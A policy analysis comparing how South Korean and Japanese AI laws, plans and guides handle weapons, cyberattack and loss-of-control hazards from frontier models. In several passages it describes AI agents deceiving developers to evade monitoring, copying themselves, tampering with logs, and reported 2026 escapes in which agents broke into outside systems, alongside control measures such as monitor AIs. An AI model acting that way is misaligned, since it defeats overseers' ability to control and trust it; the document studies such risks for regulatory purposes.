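The draft defines an AI-related safety incident (인공지능 관련 안전사고) more narrowly. According to BSA, an incident occurs when a failure of the AI or something similar ("장애 등") causes a risk to materialise or seriously harms public safety.

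A ransomware attack that closed an emergency ward would meet the harm requirement, and the theft of patient records probably would too, since privacy is a basic right. But the word "failure" is harder to apply to misuse. If a model gives a poisoner accurate instructions for making a toxic gas, the software has worked, and the developer could deny that anything failed. The ministry could reply that the safeguards failed, or it could rely on "등" ("or similar"). If the police arrested the poisoner before anyone was hurt, there might be nothing to report.

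A model escaping without causing harm probably wouldn't count either, although the EU's Code requires a report if a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

In South Korea, a company has to send a first report within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, while the shortest deadline in the EU's Code is two days. Within seven days of the first report, the company has to describe its initial response, and within fifteen days it has to explain the cause, the damage, how it removed any remaining danger and how it will prevent a repeat. According to Baker Botts, the September 2025 draft allowed seven days after a serious incident, so the ministry seems to have shortened the first deadline.

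BSA wants more time to report incidents. It says companies can't tell whether the 24 hours begin when they suspect an incident, reasonably believe one has occurred or confirm it, and it would prefer confirmation. That would work badly for loss of control. An agent loose on the internet may keep copying itself while its developer investigates, and if it is also deceiving its developer, confirmation could take weeks. A rough warning on the first day would be more useful. BSA has a better case on the final report, because fifteen days is not long to explain why a model did something nobody told it to do.

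BSA also asks the ministry to limit incidents to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and cites EU and Californian law in support. But the Californian list, as BSA itself summarises it, also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the ministry copied that provision, South Korea would have a binding description of one form of loss of control. Under BSA's proposal, companies would not have to report early signs of that hazard.

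BSA is more persuasive about incentives. It argues that if companies have to report every risk that materialises, they may assess fewer risks. The draft doesn't directly reward this, because a company that never tested its model's hacking skills would still have to report a harmful attack if it knew the model's failure had caused it. But without testing, the company would be less likely to discover the cause. A fixed list of hazards to assess, like the EU's four specified risks, would reduce the temptation to assess less. BSA instead asks for a list of harms, and terms like "death" or "property damage" might not prompt a company to consider a specific hazard such as nerve agents.

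### Who has to run the tests

The draft applies to developers of high-performance AI and to any company that brings another AI under the duty through "substantial modification" (실질적 변경). Under Article 3, all training-related computation counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but companies may leave out computation that did not materially improve performance.

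Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and a security firm uses another 6 × 10^24 fine-tuning it to find software flaws. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the decree's other conditions hold, the security firm has to assess risks across the whole lifecycle. The original developer, which did about 94% of the computation, has no safety duty under Article 32.

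BSA objects that a company in the security firm's position can't see the original training data or test results, and wants to limit such a company's duty to the risks its own changes create. That would be fairer to the firm, but if the original model could already help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, neither company would have to test for it. The security firm could run that test because it has the finished model. It would find loss of control harder to assess, because the training records it lacks might help explain why a model deceives its overseers.

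BSA also wants the ministry to confirm that the duty applies to models and not to systems, which combine a model with other components for a particular use. This makes sense for a rule based on training compute, since one model may run inside hundreds of products. But it could weaken the assessment of loss of control, because whether an agent can copy itself to another machine depends heavily on the tools and permissions the model is given.

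The legislature may revisit these questions. BSA, a member of the study group reviewing the Act, expects the group to consider the compute threshold, the choice between models and systems, and who should bear the duty. BSA does not mention a list of named hazards as a topic.

### The guideline's method

The January guideline is a reference document to help companies comply, and the ministry can revise it as the law, the technology or the known risks change. Digital Policy Alert's outline suggests a procedure with five parts:

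1. Work out whether the duty applies and which company has to carry it out.
2. Identify reasonably foreseeable risks across the lifecycle, evaluate them and reduce them.
3. Monitor the system continuously.
4. Prepare for safety incidents, including how staff will alert managers and report to outside bodies.
5. Submit the results to the ministry.

The second part matters most for loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. A list of risk types could prompt a company to check whether its model helps with weapons, and a severity scale could help it weigh a small chance of an epidemic against many minor errors. The outline mentions neither, but it is only a paragraph long and would probably omit such details even if the guideline contained them.

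The September 2025 drafts included more on testing, although the ministry may have changed them before January. Baker Botts describes a draft guideline with methods, examples and forms, including good practices for monitoring and red-teaming (adversarial testing). The draft also included three ways to measure training compute: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and hardware logs.

The draft notice of the same month set deadlines for submitting safety results. A company would file them three months after confirmation, one month after a material change or a new risk, and then every year. The one-month rule would suit cyber offence well, because a developer that discovered its model could write working attack programs would have to file within a month instead of waiting for its next annual report.

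Baker Botts also writes that the drafts extend to risks such as "bias, misuse, autonomy, and transparency". "Misuse" would include help with weapons and cyberattacks, and "autonomy" is at least related to loss of control. But the firm was summarising several documents, some about high-impact AI, so its phrase is weak evidence of what the guideline for high-performance AI contains.

Both law firms report that foreign rules and standards influenced the drafts. According to Bae, Kim & Lee, the ministry used EU and US standards to bring its guideline closer to other countries' rules. Baker Botts lists the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and standards from the Korean body TTA. Neither firm mentions the EU's Code, the only European text that could have supplied definitions of the three hazards.

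### Cyberattacks in other official guidance

Outside Article 32, South Korean officials have also responded to AI-driven cyberattacks, mostly with measures to protect computer systems. In February 2026, the presidential council on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) published *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵*, a plan for friendly hackers to look for software flaws and for organisations to fix and disclose them. The council gave very fast, large-scale attacks based on AI and cloud computing as one reason for the plan. It also argued that existing security checks, some of which happen only once a year, have fundamental limits.

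The council counted 2,383 security breaches in 2025, up 26% from 1,887 the year before, and pointed to major incidents at the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT and the online retailer Coupang. These figures don't show how many attackers used AI. The plan would be useful either way, because once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can use it, including one with a foreign model that Korean regulators can't control. But finding flaws in software is different from testing whether a new model makes attacks easier.

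Other guidance is for companies that build or use AI. The science ministry's AI Security Guidance of December 2025 is for model developers, service providers and users, according to MLex's *South Korea publishes AI security guidance, focusing on cyberthreats* (2025). In July 2026 the ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a guide to AI security red-teaming that defines targets in four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

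Security guidance of this kind usually aims to protect AI systems from attackers. The two guides may also cover attacks carried out with a model, but their subject alone doesn't show whether they do.

In September 2026 the ministry was revising a separate guideline on high-impact AI to make the criteria for that category more specific and clarify companies' duties, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, emphasised responsible development over slowing down. The revision won't help a frontier developer decide whether to test for offensive cyber capabilities.

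### The institute's risk lists and tests

Korean terms for all three hazards already appear in presentations and research. The presentation *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (2025), by AI Safety Institute director Kim Myung-joo, lists 통제 상실 ("loss of control"), 사이버 침해 ("cyber intrusion") and CBRN among other risks. The list seems to come from a report on the UK government's website, so it isn't clear that the institute adopted it as its own classification.

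*AI 위험 유형 및 사례 분석*, an earlier paper by 노, 유 and colleagues at a Korean software policy institute, used a similar term, 제어 불가 ("uncontrollability"), for one of the possible risks of future frontier models. The paper came out before the AI Basic Act passed, so the idea was already part of Korean policy research when lawmakers wrote Article 32, which does not name it.

The institute's staff have also translated and explained the EU's Code for Korean readers in *Guidebook to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Chio, Song and colleagues describe it as reference material that does not represent any institution's official position. A Korean company can use it to learn how the EU defines the hazards, but it doesn't make those definitions part of Korean law.

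The institute's tests are better evidence of its priorities. A reporter who visited in autumn 2026 wrote that it tests the latest Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous capabilities. The article, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, gives three areas as examples, which roughly match the hazards:

| Hazard | Term in Kim's presentation | Closest area of testing in 정 |
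| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN weapons | CBRN | 국가안보 ("national security") |
| Cyber offence | 사이버 침해 ("cyber intrusion") | 사이버보안 ("cybersecurity") |
| Loss of control | 통제 상실 ("loss of control") | 에이전트 자율행동 ("autonomous behaviour by agents") |

The South Korean terms match weapons risks least closely. "National security" could include help with a biological weapon, but it could also mean espionage or military planning. Autonomous behaviour also isn't the same as loss of control.

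In an interview published on 19 November, ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), Kim explained how the institute's approach to testing is changing. Fixed questions reveal little about what an agent will do, so evaluators need to watch it use several tools to complete a task in a virtual environment. In the main example, cyber offence, testers should see whether the model can find a weakness, get into a system and reach a goal there, instead of giving it separate security puzzles.

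Such tests take longer, and evaluators have to run them repeatedly, which uses more computing power. Repetition matters because attackers can also try more than once. If an agent had a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it would usually fail in a single test but would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

On weapons, Kim was concerned about expertise. Evaluating a model that helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different specialists from evaluating one that gets teenagers addicted, and Kim said the institute can't do every safety evaluation itself. Private firms would handle particular fields with the institute's support. That makes sense for many risks, but tests on chemical weapons can produce dangerous information, so the government would need to choose the firms for those tests carefully.

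Kim also said that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean. If a model refused a request about a toxic gas in English but answered it in Korean, for example, a foreign evaluation would miss the problem.

Kim recommended deciding in advance what information an agent can access and which tasks it may carry out, and having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important files or spending money. People can't follow every step an agent takes across several programs, so Kim also recommended having a second AI monitor the agent and keeping records that let investigators trace why it acted.

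These are practical ways to keep control of an agent, and more specific than the provisions BSA quotes from the draft notice. They work best against mistakes and excessive permissions. An agent that hid its actions or tampered with its records could defeat some of them, so a developer would also need to test for deception.

Kim gave no test scores in the interview. The institute has evaluated models in a government project to develop Korean foundation models, and took part in evaluations before Kakao, a Korean internet company, and the National Assembly deployed AI. It has also studied agent safety with a research institute in Singapore. The institute therefore has experience, but these examples don't establish how well any model could attack a network or help with a weapon.

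### Access and money

The institute can test a new model before release only if the developer allows it. Kim, the institute's director, told ZDNet Korea that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate their models, and wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The models that matter most for Article 32 are probably foreign, since Park found that no Korean model had reached the compute threshold by spring 2026. South Korea therefore depends on American companies for early access to many of the models its safety duty was meant to cover.

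The institute provides evidence but cannot block a release. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its dangerous functions, so even a very worrying test result would have no automatic effect.

Kim has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks so that a problem during testing can't spread. The request is sensible given the summer's escapes. Kim also proposed a procedure for obtaining information about incidents abroad that harm Korean users, including logs of the instructions an AI received and the actions it took. Investigators could use these logs to check whether a person had ordered the harmful action, which would help them tell misuse from loss of control.

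Money may limit this work. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported that the government plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. Data centres and chips cost far more than evaluators, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the safety budget is too small. But the cyber tests Kim describes also need a lot of computing power, which the institute would have to pay for while hiring specialists in fields as different as chemistry and network security.

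## What Japan's AI law and two Basic Plans say

Japan's AI Act names none of the three hazards in the articles that set out its principles, duties and measures. The first AI Basic Plan names cyberattacks, and the second adds terrorism with CBRN weapons or explosives (CBRNE). Neither plan has a term for loss of control.

### Crime and "inappropriate methods" in the AI Act

Article 3(4) contains the AI Act's main risk wording. It states that developing or using AI for wrongful purposes (不正な目的) or by inappropriate methods (不適切な方法) could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to citizens' peaceful lives, rights and interests. The government must therefore take necessary measures. The only example is making AI development and use transparent.

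The reference to crime covers misuse hazards such as a model's help with killing people with a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's network, since both acts are crimes. It applies without proof of the "broad and significant" effects that South Korea's decree requires. The theft of bank records, a doubtful case under that decree, is covered in Japan both as a crime and as a leak of personal information.

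Loss of control fits Article 3(4) less well because its wording is about what people do. A company that gave an untested agent free access to the internet might have used an "inappropriate method". But if its engineers followed the best known practice and the agent still copied itself to a rented machine, nobody would have had a wrongful purpose, and the method would look inappropriate only in hindsight. One advantage of Article 3(4) is that it applies to research and development as well as use, so an escape during testing is within its scope. Lawyers have questioned whether the EU's Act reaches that far.

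Article 3(2) of the Act also cites AI's importance for national security (安全保障) as a reason to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and to make the industry more competitive. The Act does not present AI as a hazard to national security.

Under Article 7 of the Act, businesses that develop or provide AI products, or use AI in their work, should try to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with government measures. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, describes these obligations as limited. A developer could meet them without testing whether its model helps with weapons, and the Act has no chapter on penalties.

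Article 16 tasks the government with studying AI trends and analysing cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed people's rights. The government can then give guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". The Japan Times reported that the law allows the government to disclose the names of malicious businesses when someone uses AI for crime. Article 16 doesn't mention publishing names, so this power presumably comes from the phrase "other necessary measures".

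The threat of publicity might deter a company that sells fraud tools, but it is less suited to a respectable developer whose model turns out to have dangerous virology capabilities. Analysing cases after harm has occurred is also a poor way to deal with an epidemic, although Article 16 allows other research too, so officials could study a hazard before anyone is hurt.

### The Article 13 guidelines

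Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines that follow the "purport" (趣旨) of international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. They cover the "appropriateness" (適正性) of AI research, development and use. In the first Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office explains appropriateness as starting with transparency, fairness and safety.

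Article 13 doesn't require the government to name any specific hazard. It refers to international norms without specifying which ones, and following the purport of a norm is looser than adopting its list of hazards. The reference still matters because Japan led the Hiroshima Process, whose code of conduct lists CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication. It would be natural to interpret "safety" in the guidelines with those hazards in mind.

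Article 7 probably does not make the guidelines binding, since Japan's Cabinet Office describes them as part of an effort to encourage voluntary steps. Companies "must cooperate" with government measures under the article, and an official might argue that the guidelines are one, but that reading would be strained. A company that declined to follow the guidelines would risk official advice and bad publicity, but probably not a legal sanction.

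### How the list of risks changed

The Cabinet adopted the first plan, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), four days after the guidelines. Both plans divide AI risks into the same three groups but give different examples.

| Group | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Misjudgments, hallucinations, inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
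| Social | Discrimination, criminal use, excessive dependence, infringements of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, disinformation | Unclear responsibility, effects on employment |
| National security | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks |

Neither language version of the first plan mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such weapons could fit under "criminal use", or under national security, where the list is open-ended. The Japanese text that went to the headquarters before adoption has サイバー攻撃等, "cyberattacks and the like".

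The Cabinet Office must have known about them, because the same plan presents Japan as the country that led the Hiroshima Process. The list's purpose is a better explanation. The Cabinet Office wrote that the listed risks "understandably cause public anxiety", and it wanted to dispel that anxiety so that more people would try AI. A list written for that purpose will naturally include hallucinations and invasions of privacy, which people encounter in daily life, before nerve agents.

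In the first plan, the Cabinet Office uses the term "dual-use" positively, to explain how AI could contribute to national security technology and peacebuilding. In arms control, the term is usually a warning that a civilian technology can also serve military ends.

The English and Japanese texts differ slightly. The Japanese list of social risks includes anxiety about jobs and the economy (雇用・経済不安), which the English list omits. The second plan's English version also omits two references to deepfakes that appear in the Japanese text submitted to the headquarters shortly before adoption. None of these differences adds or removes any of the three hazards.

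### Cyberattacks and Project YATA-Shield

In the first plan, cyberattacks are mainly a matter for the police. Under one measure, the National Police Agency and the communications ministry respond to crimes that misuse AI, "such as cyberattacks and fraud". The Cabinet Office also recognised attacks that use AI as a new cybersecurity challenge, but didn't describe what AI adds to an attack.

The second plan does. As well as warning of agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks autonomously, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that such threats "are materializing", for example through the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities. The response now involves twelve ministries and agencies, and much of it comes under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield. The measures include:

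- alerts to operators of critical infrastructure and to software vendors
- early work in fields such as finance, which other sectors can then copy
- training for cybersecurity staff
- checks of important government systems with the help of frontier models
- cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers

Almost all of these measures protect the possible targets of an attack. This is sensible because a Japanese hospital needs repaired software whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none at all, and because the protection doesn't depend on any developer's cooperation. But the list includes no instruction for developers to test their models before release.

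One measure does concern the models themselves, and directs J-AISI to collect information on their "cybersecurity performance" (サイバーセキュリティ性能) and evaluate it. The phrase could mean how well a model attacks, defends, or resists attackers. The measure opens with the danger that better AI makes cyberattacks more likely, so the evaluation probably covers attacking skill. It may also cover defensive skill, since the government plans to use these models to find its own security weaknesses. Testing whether a model can find an unknown flaw would help assess both.

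### CBRNE terrorism

The second plan's only mention of CBRNE terrorism is in a measure developed from the first plan's item on crime. The Cabinet Office added terrorism to the threats to be addressed and the Cabinet Secretariat to the bodies responsible. The police agency remains in charge.

The English translation leaves it unclear whether the measure is about AI-assisted weapons. In the English, the words "that maliciously use AI" describe only cyberattacks, so the item could refer to CBRNE terrorism of any kind. In the Japanese, the equivalent phrase, ＡＩを悪用した, comes before a list of cyberattacks, crimes and terrorism, and can apply to the whole list. The item probably refers to terrorism that misuses AI, because the first plan's item applied the same phrase to all the crimes it listed, and a measure on terrorism without AI would be out of place in an AI plan.

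On that reading, the plan names the weapons hazard as an example. Unlike the EU Code, it includes explosives, but it leaves out accidents and probably also state-run weapons programmes, which the Code covers.

The measure contains little that would help against a weapon. The only action it specifies is improving the ability to deal with "AI-related cyber incidents", which would not help against a nerve agent. The health and defence ministries, which the government would need in a biological or chemical attack, both have a part in the cybersecurity measure but not in this one. Other plans may well cover those emergencies, but as AI policy, this measure gives the police a task without specifying a method or requiring anyone to measure uplift.

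### The nearest wording to loss of control

Three passages in the second plan come close to loss of control, but each describes something different.

The first is the technical risk of "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions". The Japanese, 不具合の連鎖による大規模障害, uses ordinary words for defects and breakdowns. In such a chain, one company's AI purchasing agent might misread an order and cause the supplier's agent to shut down a production line. People could lose control if the chain spread faster than they could react. But the passage would also cover a failure that an engineer quickly stops by cutting the power. If an agent evaded its operators without malfunctioning, the passage wouldn't clearly apply.

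In the second passage, on remedies, the Cabinet Office calls for technical standards that build "control functions" (制御機能) into the design of AI models, and for evaluations based on those standards. This could become the most useful of the three passages, because a standard might require a reliable shutdown command or a limit on what an agent may access, but it might equally require only a content filter. The plan doesn't describe any control function, and it uses the same term in a measure against disinformation. In a separate measure, J-AISI is to develop the ability to evaluate models, traceability and "technical controls such as guardrails", and to support information sharing in a crisis. Traceability would help investigators work out what an escaped agent had done. None of these measures calls for developers to test whether their models would resist being switched off.

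Third, the plan envisages people using AI "while retaining responsibility for decision-making". A footnote describes three arrangements now under discussion:

- **Human in the loop:** a person takes part directly as the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** people design and monitor the process but leave the work to the AI.
- **Human in the lead:** people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative.

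These ideas concern who should decide and who should answer for the result, not whether a person can stop the system. A manager can be fully responsible for an agent that no longer follows instructions. The passage also appears in the plan's section on work, education and human skills, while the measures against cyberattacks and terrorism are in the section on governance.

The Japanese text uses several words for "control", including 制御, the engineering term; 統制, for people controlling AI as a tool; and 統御, for managing several models so as not to depend on one supplier. It doesn't pair any of them with a word for losing control.

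The Cabinet Office also mentions "AI creating AI" as a recent advance that helps make agents possible. It presents this as progress, whereas the EU's Code and the Hiroshima Code treat it as a source of risk. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the same ability speeds up useful work, but the Japanese plan does not mention that other governments also see a danger in it.

Officials could respond to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 under two of the plan's risk categories, but neither would direct them to ask why the models did it. The agents broke into other organisations' systems, so the incidents resemble the "autonomous cyberattacks" that the plan treats as a national security risk. But the plan's measures against cyberattacks are aimed at people who misuse AI, and no one had ordered these attacks. The incidents are also a technical risk, because the companies'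 containment failed.

### What J-AISI is supposed to evaluate

The second plan's most direct commitment on frontier models is for J-AISI to evaluate them proactively "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security". This could cover all three hazards, since a biological attack, a power grid collapse and an uncontrolled agent inside a government network would all threaten national security. The wording is broad enough that J-AISI wouldn't need a new mandate to test for any of them.

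It is also general enough that J-AISI could test for only one. The plan leaves open:

- which threatening events to look for, apart from the separate task on cybersecurity
- which models count as frontier models
- whether the evaluation happens before or after release
- how J-AISI gets access to a foreign company's model
- what result would be bad enough to require action

The Japanese plan uses the term 高性能ＡＩ, literally "high-performance AI", which is also the name of a South Korean category. The Korean category has a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the Japanese plan neither sets a threshold nor defines the term. The July English version uses "highly capable frontier AI" instead. The translators seem to have replaced the phrase throughout, because the English version now also promises research on "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors", where the Japanese means high-performance AI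 chips.

If J-AISI discovers that a new American model can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen, under the plan its findings should feed into the government's rules and guidelines and the work of ministries. Article 25 of the AI Act lets the headquarters ask a company for cooperation when this is especially necessary, and Article 16 lets the government give the company advice. Officials could also cite the duty to cooperate in Article 7. But none of the Act's measures, which are in Articles 11 to 17, allows the government to delay the model's release. The plan relies on the developer listening, and the developer probably would, because few companies want a public dispute with a government over biological weapons.

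It is also unclear how many people J-AISI will have for this work. In the first plan, the government promised to double J-AISI's staff immediately. Its benchmark was the UK's institute, with about 200 people and an initial budget of around £100 million. In the second plan, the government promises more technical experts but gives no number.

The first plan has the government take "necessary measures" in light of J-AISI's evaluations, but doesn't give J-AISI the power to impose them on a developer. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) overstates the institute's power when it summarises the plan as strengthening J-AISI to evaluate AI and "implement risk-based measures".

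### The June draft and Claude Mythos

The government released a draft of the second plan on 19 June 2026, less than six months after adopting the first. The draft's wording on hazards barely changed before the Cabinet approved the plan on 14 July. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), already contained the CBRNE item, Project YATA-Shield and J-AISI's evaluations of frontier models.

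The Japanese draft used the term 自律行動型ＡＩ, "AI that acts autonomously", for agentic AI, and the later text uses エージェント型ＡＩ, "agent-type AI". The new term drops the word for autonomy, but the Cabinet Office kept that word in the warnings about autonomous cyberattacks, so it doesn't seem to have been playing down the danger. In other revisions, it added the unauthorised use of people's voices to the concerns about AI and promised measures to keep young people safe.

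The public had little time to propose more. On 23 June, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that people had less than a week to comment and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. The association was concerned about industry's input, but a short deadline makes it just as hard for a virologist to explain what a weapons test should measure.

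When a government panel of AI experts met on 26 June, officials from the national cybersecurity office and the police agency attended as observers, according to the minutes. The twelve members present included computer scientists, lawyers and company executives, and none had a listed post in biosecurity or weapons control. This fits the plan's much fuller treatment of cyberattacks, though someone may still have raised those subjects.

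Two Jiji Press articles connect that emphasis with Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos. *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported that the draft, with models such as Claude Mythos "in mind", highlighted cyberattacks. After the Cabinet's decision, *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) mentioned the model's launch as part of the background to the revision.

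The plan doesn't mention Anthropic or Claude Mythos, but the reporting and the timing make it likely that the model influenced the passages on cybersecurity. It was probably not the only reason for an early revision, since much of the new plan is about getting businesses and public bodies to adopt agents. The reports don't connect the model with the CBRNE item.

If Claude Mythos did prompt the changes, it shows that Japanese officials add a hazard to the next version of the plan after a new model makes the danger concrete. This works reasonably well for cyberattacks, because defenders can repair software after a warning, but it would work badly for an engineered pathogen, because the first convincing demonstration might be an outbreak.

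### The promised review of the AI Act

The second plan commits the government to review its AI rules, including the AI Act, "proactively and continuously". The Cabinet Office gives the emergence of frontier models as a reason. The headquarters will also gather information on incidents and evaluations, and encourage ministries to use it when they review their own rules. The first plan also promised a review of existing regulations, but mainly to let people use AI in more situations.

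The government still has that older aim in the second plan, where it also promises to review rules under the AI Act as part of a drive to rebuild organisations around AI. Because the review is supposed to make adoption easier and also respond to more serious risks, it could lead to fewer obligations or more. The plan doesn't set a deadline or name any article for amendment. The Cabinet Office intends to revise the plan about once a year, so the next version would be due around July 2027.

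The guidelines would be quicker to change than the Act because the headquarters can adopt them without a vote in parliament. The headquarters could add the three hazards and recommend a test for each. Adding "weapons" to the list in Article 3(4) of the Act would achieve little by itself. To oblige a developer to run a test, lawmakers would also have to give companies a more specific duty than the one in Article 7.

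## What Japan's business guidelines and safety-institute guides say

Japan's voluntary guidance covers all three hazards, though its AI Act names none of them. The government's guidelines for business reproduce the Hiroshima Code's list of risks. J-AISI's evaluation guide has a test question on weapons and cyberattacks and, since July 2026, a section on keeping control of AI agents.

### The Hiroshima list in the business guidelines

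Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry publish the guidelines for business, which are separate from the Article 13 guidelines. Version 1.2, translated into English as *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), came out on 31 March 2026. It was still the latest version in August, according to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026).

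The ministries call the guidelines "non-binding soft law". A company that ignores them faces no fine, but the ministries point out that it may lose business if society considers its efforts insufficient. One Asia Lawyers Group thinks companies still need to act, because these guidelines and the Article 13 guidelines set the practical norms on matters the Act doesn't cover.

The hazards appear in Part 3, which is for developers. It first covers topics that apply to every AI developer, such as training data, bias, security and record-keeping. The rest is for developers of "advanced AI systems" and reproduces the Hiroshima Code in Japanese. The Code's first item contains its full list of risks to consider in testing, including CBRN, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replication.

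The ministries define advanced AI systems as the most advanced ones, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI. They set no compute threshold, so a company must judge for itself whether the list applies to its model.

Version 1.2 made the list more prominent but weakened the request to follow it. The ministries' comparison of the two versions indicates that Part 3 of version 1.1 contained only short summaries of the Code and referred readers to an appendix for the rest. Version 1.1 said developers of advanced systems "should comply" with the Code (遵守すべきである), while version 1.2 says it is "desirable to refer to" it (参照することが望ましい). According to the outlines of the two versions, the appendix heading also changed, from matters to comply with when developing advanced AI systems to just the name of the Code.

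The ministries may just have wanted more accurate wording for a voluntary code, and neither version is legally binding. But under the old wording, a customer could have criticized a developer that skipped weapons tests for not doing what it "should" do. The developer can now answer that it read the list and decided the tests were unnecessary.

The ministries use firmer wording for the Hiroshima principles, which are more general than the Code. In Part 2, they write that businesses "should act in accordance with" the principles, the first of which is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. The ministries therefore ask businesses more firmly to assess risks in general than to assess the particular risks on the list.

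The Japanese text also helps interpret two phrases in the Code. The English "as appropriate" leaves developers room to skip some of the listed risks, but the Japanese, 適切に注意を払う, is closer to "pay proper attention". That reads more like a standard for how well to address the risks than a choice about whether to address them. The English also refers to "AI actors" who try to circumvent safeguards. The Japanese term, AI関係者 ("people involved with AI"), confirms that the phrase refers to people, not AI systems.

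### Human control in the business guidelines

The guidelines come closest to the ordinary meaning of loss of control in the safety principle in Part 2. It calls on developers, providers and users of AI to ensure that humans can control the system (制御可能性, "controllability"). How much control is necessary depends on the system's purpose and on how serious and likely the harm to people's rights would be, including harm from unintended behaviour by the AI.

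This passage covers more than the Hiroshima list, which applies to the server agent only because the agent copied itself. Under the safety principle, the agent's developer should also have made sure that someone could still stop it. The principle is weak here because the ministries tie the necessary degree of control to rights violations, and the agent has not yet violated anyone's rights.

Part 3 contains the word 制御不能 ("uncontrollable"), but only in an example about robots connected to an AI system. Under the guidelines, developers should look for ways to minimise such risks, for instance with guardrails. The ministries also describe a developer's role after a model is in use as including alignment, which means adjusting the model to act in line with human intentions and values. They present alignment as a way to maintain and improve performance, and don't mention models that resist it.

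Developers that follow the Hiroshima Code are expected to take part in the OECD's reporting framework. By March 2026, 25 organisations had published responses, nine of them Japanese companies. The ministries promote the framework partly for its internal benefits to companies, such as better cooperation between teams. Taking part doesn't show that a company tested for any of the three hazards.

### A test for harmful answers

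The Hiroshima list gives developers subjects to consider but no tests. J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), its guide to evaluation perspectives on AI safety, gives examples of what to test. Version 1.20 of 7 July 2026 draws on the business guidelines and on documents from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The guide is written for managers and executives at companies that develop or provide AI systems.

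Section 3.1, on controlling harmful output, names weapons and cyberattacks in a single test item. The company enters test data related to harmful information and checks whether the system omits that information or refuses to respond. The first kind of harmful information is anything "usable" (利用され得る) for crimes such as cyberattacks and terrorism, or for CBRN. The second is material that could distress users, such as discriminatory language.

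This item tests a safeguard. It doesn't measure uplift, because the company learns what the system will say but not how much its answers would increase a person's ability to do harm.

Suppose a company enters 500 dangerous requests and the system refuses 490, a refusal rate of 98%. The company then runs a separate study where beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as growing a pathogen. Of 100 beginners with only the internet, 20 succeed, and of another 100 who also have the system, 35 succeed. Nobody could have predicted this uplift of 15 percentage points from the refusal rate, because the beginners ask why their cultures are dying or which temperature to use, and there is little reason for a system to refuse such questions.

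The test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. A lot of ordinary chemistry is "usable" for a chemical weapon. A system that explained how nerve agents affect the body could fail the test, even though encyclopedias contain the same explanation and it gives a poisoner no practical help.

J-AISI's item also differs from an uplift or capability test in which version of the model the company examines. It checks whether the finished system refuses, while testers under the EU's Code need the version with the fewest safeguards. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens could pass J-AISI's test and still be very dangerous if someone removed its protections.

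J-AISI's choice makes sense for many of its readers. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model can check whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but it probably can't run a laboratory study or get a version of the model without safeguards. The item is only a starting point for the few companies that train frontier models.

Three other items help a little with the gap:

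- **Combined inputs.** Section 3.1 covers text and images that seem harmless separately but become harmful together. A photograph of laboratory equipment with the question "what should I do next?" could be an example.
- **Harmful code.** Section 3.6 asks whether the system refuses to write or run code that could have harmful results. This is closer to cyber offence than the item on information, because working attack code can do damage without further effort.
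- **Training data.** Section 3.9 asks whether a system's data contains information usable for cyberattacks or terrorism.

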